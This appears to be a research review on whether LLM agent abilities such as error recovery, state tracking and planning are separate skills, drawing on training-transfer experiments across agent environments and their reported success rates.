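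Noticing an error was only weakly related to finishing the task. On average across the six agents, the agent finished the task in 15.6% of runs where it recognised the error and 12.2% of the rest. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of ordinary desktop tasks but noticed between 8% and 19% of its errors, depending on how long after the mistake it resumed. OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% and noticed between 14% and 26%. These noticing rates are hard to compare because each agent faced its own errors, and a strong agent's remaining errors are probably subtler, since it avoids or fixes the obvious ones. To show that the weaker agent is better at noticing errors, Hu and colleagues would need to give both agents the same errors, as Dokme and colleagues did.

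Duan and colleagues' data suggest that recovery might itself be several skills, which differ by type of error. Once an agent had recovered from an error, it recovered from 76.0% of errors of the same type later in that run and 47.5% of errors of other types. The agent may have learned a repair it could reuse, but the types of error it had already recovered from are also likely to be easier, and that alone could produce the gap. On the same set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%, as we would expect if recovery improved with general capability.

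### How recovery scores can mislead

Researchers sometimes restart an agent from a failed state several times, try different responses and check whether the same one does best each time. Agreement between rounds may mean that the result is reliable, but *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also occur when every response fails. The study compared three responses to 12 failed command-line tasks: retrying, checking the current result and handing over to a new agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna and one attempt per response, rounds agreed on the best response 85.4% of the time, but the chosen response then succeeded in only 1.4% of fresh attempts. In every case of agreement, all three responses had failed and so tied for best.

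The problem remains even when one response is better. Suppose two responses succeed 90% and 80% of the time. If each gets one attempt, the better one wins with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the worse one with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Otherwise they tie. If they succeed only 20% and 10% of the time, the probabilities are the same: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A list of winners therefore can't distinguish an agent that nearly always recovers from one that rarely does. Xu and colleagues recommend also reporting the success rates and how often every response failed.

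In 487 of the 864 runs in this experiment, the model failed to follow the benchmark's protocol, so its low success rate may partly reflect trouble with the required format. When nearly every model scores zero, as on the τ²-Bench errors without a plan, we can't tell from the scores whether the models all lack the same ability or each fail at a different stage.

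## Whether training one part improves the others

Training experiments can provide stronger evidence than correlations between scores, because researchers change one thing and measure what else changes. If training an agent to repair its mistakes also makes it better at planning, the two skills must have something in common.

The single-capacity view predicts that practice at one subskill will improve the others. The many-parts view predicts that it won't, and the intermediate view predicts that the others will improve, but less than the trained one. All three predict that getting better at recovering from mistakes will help an agent finish whole tasks, because agents make mistakes in whole tasks. So an experiment that trains one subskill and tests only whole tasks can't decide between them.

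### Practice in one environment

Most training experiments have models practise whole tasks through reinforcement learning, which makes the actions that led to success more likely. A common version gives the model several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward R with the average:

A = (R − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a success earns 10 points, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives an A of 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training then makes every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed one less likely. The plan, tool calls and repairs within an attempt all get the same credit, so this method can't target one subskill.

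*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time. In WebShop, the agent finds and buys a product that fits a description. In Sokoban, it pushes a box across a grid without getting it stuck. In ALFWorld, it does household chores by typing commands, and in SciWorld it runs laboratory experiments the same way. The model could do almost none of the laboratory tasks, so the researchers first had it imitate expert demonstrations of them, along with its own earlier runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent, with the trained environment in bold.

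| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Training raised success by 20 to 61 points in the environment where the model practised and lowered it in all the others. In a second experiment, the researchers started from a version of the model that had practised only a little in WebShop, and they left out SciWorld. Four of the six scores in untrained environments fell, and the other two rose by 0.3 and 1.5 points.

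### Shared skill or less forgetting?

Training did not transfer better between similar environments. ALFWorld's household tasks and SciWorld's laboratory tasks both involve handling objects with typed commands, yet the model scored lower on SciWorld after training on ALFWorld (10.0%) than after training on box puzzles (13.0%) or shopping (13.8%).

Liu and colleagues proposed that two other properties of the training environment matter. The first is how much information the agent has to read, measured by the average length of the text describing the current state. This was about 3,100 characters in Sokoban and WebShop, 2,850 in SciWorld and 1,570 in ALFWorld. The second is planning complexity, measured by how many steps the starting model took, with every failed attempt counted as 50 steps. Training on Sokoban or SciWorld, which were fairly high on both measures, harmed performance in other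 environments the least.

Four environments are too few to establish this, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative. Their measure of planning complexity may also have little to do with planning, because an environment can be hard for many other reasons. The measure counts failures as 50 steps, which makes it largely a failure rate, and it ranks the four environments in exactly the reverse order of the starting model's success in them.

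The evidence about information is better because the researchers varied how much of it the agent saw. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. This raised the score in 11 of 15 comparisons in environments the agent had not trained in. For example, after training in WebShop, the success rate in ALFWorld was 25.8% with the added details and 17.0% without them.

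If the agents had learned to pick out the relevant facts, which is part of state tracking, and then used this skill elsewhere, their scores in untrained environments should have risen above the starting model's. Only one of the 15 scores did, reaching 25.8% in ALFWorld compared with the starting model's 21.9%. In the other cases, the added details at best made the drop in score smaller. The details may just have kept the model from forming habits that suit only one environment. A shared skill could still exist if forgetting lowered the scores more than the skill raised them.

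Comparing the two starting models also points to forgetting. Sokoban training cut WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model with a little WebShop practice, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model that had also imitated WebShop runs. The two tasks require the same skills in both cases, so the difference must come from how the researchers had prepared each model.

Reasoning before acting also seemed to reduce forgetting. The model succeeded in WebShop 1.0% of the time after training on ALFWorld without reasoning, compared with 30.5% when it could reason. But the researchers also turned reasoning off during testing, so this gap doesn't measure forgetting alone.

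*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a model's KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far training has moved its outputs, predicts how much it forgets. A fairer test for a shared skill would therefore compare models that training had moved equally far.

### Small gains in place of losses

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar experiment with different results. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making objects from recipes) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). The scores below are for the larger model.

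| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Fifteen of the 20 scores in untrained environments rose. The average gain was 3.4 points in untrained environments and 41.5 points in the trained one. For the smaller model, the average gains were 3.3 and 50.7 points, respectively.

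The two studies got opposite results even for the same pair of environments. Training on ALFWorld lowered WebShop scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment but raised them in this one, most likely because Liu and colleagues' model had already been trained on WebShop and so had skill there to lose. The studies also used different model families. Whether transfer looks positive or negative can therefore depend on a model's earlier training as well as on how its skills are related.

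Xi and colleagues attribute the largest gain, 18.5 points in WebShop after SearchQA training, to both environments involving search. In one example, the untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the search box, while the trained agent searched for the key details. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding about similarity if a shared step matters more than a shared setting. But WebShop training improved SearchQA by only 2.1 points, so a shared step doesn't guarantee a large gain in both directions.

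A gain like this might not require any new skill. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a mathematical model of training on reasoning problems, reinforcement learning rules out some strategies and keeps the model's original preferences among the rest. On a new task,

chance of a strategy that works = P(survives and works) ÷ P(survives),

where both probabilities are those of the original model. Suppose an agent pastes in the whole instruction 50% of the time, searches for key details 30% of the time and browses at random 20% of the time, and only searching for key details works. If training elsewhere removes the habit of pasting, success rises from 30% to 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. If training removes the habit of searching for details, success falls to zero. Both effects come from suppressing a habit.

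The largest loss was on WebShop, where BabyAI training cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent had come to rely on the list of allowed actions that BabyAI supplies at every step. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so reliance on the list can't be the whole explanation.

Models accumulated abilities even though transfer between environments was weak. After the larger model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. A developer could therefore build a broadly capable agent by training it in one environment after another, as in Burnham's "contingent" world.

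### Training coding subskills separately

In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on narrow exercises and then tested it on whole jobs. The model learned to imitate stronger models' successful runs on one of four exercises: finding a function from its description, finding the code responsible for a reported problem, finding everything a function depends on, and writing a missing function. For comparison, they also trained it separately on complete repairs. Each kind of training used about 500 examples, except the combination of all four exercises in the last row, which used about 4,500. The scores are percentages of tasks completed.

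| Training | Repairing software | Writing tests | Building a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Complete repairs | 10.6 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| Finding a function | 12.8 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Finding the faulty code | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| Finding dependencies | 6.4 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Writing a function | 7.8 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| All four exercises | 15.0 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

Every exercise improved performance on all three jobs, and practice at finding functions helped with repairs slightly more than practice at repairs did. Practice at a whole job could lower performance on a related one. In a model with 32 billion parameters, training on two of three collections of repair examples lowered test-writing scores, in one case from 9.0% to 2.8%, while training on the four exercises together raised them to 16.9%.

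Broad gains like these could come from a shared subskill, such as exploring a large program, or from learning to operate the harness. Xie and colleagues found evidence of both. In the function-finding exercise, the agent had to write a comment in the right file. When the researchers removed the editing commands from the examples and put the same plan in a message instead, the benefit for software repair collapsed. After training on all four exercises, the agent avoided getting stuck repeating an action in 98% of repair runs, up from 60%. Training on runs by OpenAI's o3-mini, which often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns, caused the student model to stop calling tools, and joining the turns fixed this.

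But a shared format wasn't sufficient. Training on single-file programming problems transferred poorly to software repair, even with the same harness and tools. It helped even less than training on writing documentation inside a large program. Exploring the program therefore seems to be a real shared component of software work, though not necessarily of agency in general. None of the exercises isolates planning, persistence or recovery.

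### Training error recovery

Hu and colleagues come closest to training one of the five subskills. They collected runs in which desktop agents had made a mistake without noticing it, then gave Qwen3.5-35B a hint about the mistake and had it continue each run. If it failed repeatedly, a teacher model tried instead. They kept 8,577 continuations that completed the task, removed the hints, and trained Qwen3.5-35B on these continuations so that it would learn to find mistakes without being told.

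They compared this with training on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. The last two columns of the table give success on ordinary tasks from a clean start. They built the workflows from MyPCBench tasks, while Odysseys consists of tasks on live websites outside the training environment. A task counted as complete if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Training | Errors noticed | Complete recoveries | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
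|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recovery improved performance on ordinary tasks more than training on successful runs did. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors on MyPCBench and 1.4 on Odysseys, so the result is less certain for unfamiliar tasks. The comparison rules out extra practice in the same environment as the only cause of the improvement, which most transfer experiments don't do.

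This result doesn't show that recovery and planning are one ability. Ordinary runs contain mistakes, so an agent that repairs more of them will finish more tasks even if it plans no better. But complete recoveries rose by less than two points, while success on MyPCBench rose by 15. The trained model may mostly have caught small mistakes before they became as hard to fix as those in the recovery test. It may also have learned from the ordinary work that followed each repair, or by imitating the teacher. Testing planning and state tracking separately, before and after training, would help distinguish these explanations.

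*ReflectPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents to recover from errors, and reports that they learned to some extent to find and correct their own. But the training also rewards good execution, so the results can't show the effect of recovery practice alone.

### Training state prediction and combining skills

Experiments on predicting how actions change the environment, which is close to state tracking, have found narrower transfer. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), models learned to predict the next state of a simple game before they practised playing it. Learning to predict on a 4 × 4 grid helped them play on a 6 × 6 grid, although they also had training that the comparison models lacked. The benefit did not extend to games with different rules. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) also trained next-state prediction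 and improved agents' performance in the environment where they had practised predicting.

Skills may therefore be divided by environment as well as by subskill. An agent that tracks a grid game well has partly learned how that game works, which won't help it track phone lines. "State tracking" could name many environment-specific abilities, just as "inhibition" in people may be a label for tasks that have little in common.

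Separate skills also have to work together. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) trained models on two components of a reasoning task, one that relied on memory and one that relied on information in the input. Models that had learned both components then learned the whole task from less than a tenth of the combined examples. In this case, the models needed only a little practice at coordinating the two skills. The tasks did not involve acting in an environment, where coordination is probably harder.

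### Skills in written files

Developers can also give an agent a skill without changing its parameters. A skill file contains written instructions that the harness adds to the model's input when a task seems to call for them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillComposer*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write, merge and improve such files for another model. On programming contest problems, a 27-billion-parameter model scored:

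| Source of the skill files | Score |
|---|---|
| No files | 79.7% |
| Untrained writer | 81.4% |
| Writer trained on customer service | 82.9% |
| Writer trained on code | 84.0% |

Training on customer service raised performance on code by 1.5 points, more than half of the 2.6 points gained by training on code itself. This suggests that turning experience into useful instructions is a fairly general ability. But the differences are small, each score comes from the best of several rounds, and this experiment did not test whether training on code improves customer service.

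Zhang and colleagues also trained the writer only on retail calls and tested it on airline calls. Success was 68.8% without files, 77.5% with files from the untrained writer, and 82.5% with files from the trained writer. They present this as transfer to a new domain, but training accounts for only 5 of the 13.7 points gained.

The files themselves transfer less reliably. MemP, a method that extracts procedures from successful runs, raised a small model's customer-service score from 79.5% to 82.0% but lowered its programming score from 56.6% to 47.4%. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Trace2Skill* that the same file can help one model and hurt another. Spreadsheet instructions written by people raised a 122-billion-parameter model's score from 27.7% to 48.3% but lowered a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 19.0% to 9.7%.

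In another case, the smaller model wrote a file based on its own failures at editing spreadsheets. The file improved the larger model's editing by only 1 point, but raised its accuracy at answering questions about tables from 23.7% to 81.4%. If the file had improved a general ability to handle spreadsheets, it should have helped with editing too, so it more likely supplied some fact about opening the tables or presenting the answers. The larger model's parameters hadn't changed, so its low score without the file didn't mean it lacked the underlying abilities.

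### Larger models and many environments

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, often trained in a single environment. A larger model might learn more general lessons from the same practice, and practice in many environments might prevent habits that suit only one. Xi and colleagues' models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, had nearly the same average gain in untrained environments, but that difference in size is too small to show what happens in models many times larger.

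The best large-scale evidence comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a leading Chinese model. DeepSeek trained an early version of the model with reinforcement learning on artificially generated agent tasks alone, and it then did substantially better on τ²-Bench and two other tests of tool use. Broad practice can therefore improve performance on tasks outside the training set. But all three tests require tool calls, so part of the gain may come from handling tools more reliably.

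Training on many tasks and environments doesn't remove this problem by itself. *Agent World Model* (2026) trains agents on 3,315 tasks in 526 artificial environments and tests them on three outside benchmarks. It adapts those benchmarks so that agents use every tool through the same two commands. This makes the tests practical to run, but an unfamiliar harness would be a harder test of general skill.

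Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish experiments that show which training improved which ability. Direct practice can be worth buying even if transfer is broad, so their spending on specialised environments doesn't show that they have found transfer to be narrow. In Xi and colleagues' results for the larger model, practising in the target environment helped about 12 times as much as practising in another one. On those figures, a company that wants a better insurance agent would pay for insurance tasks even if every other environment it owned helped a little.
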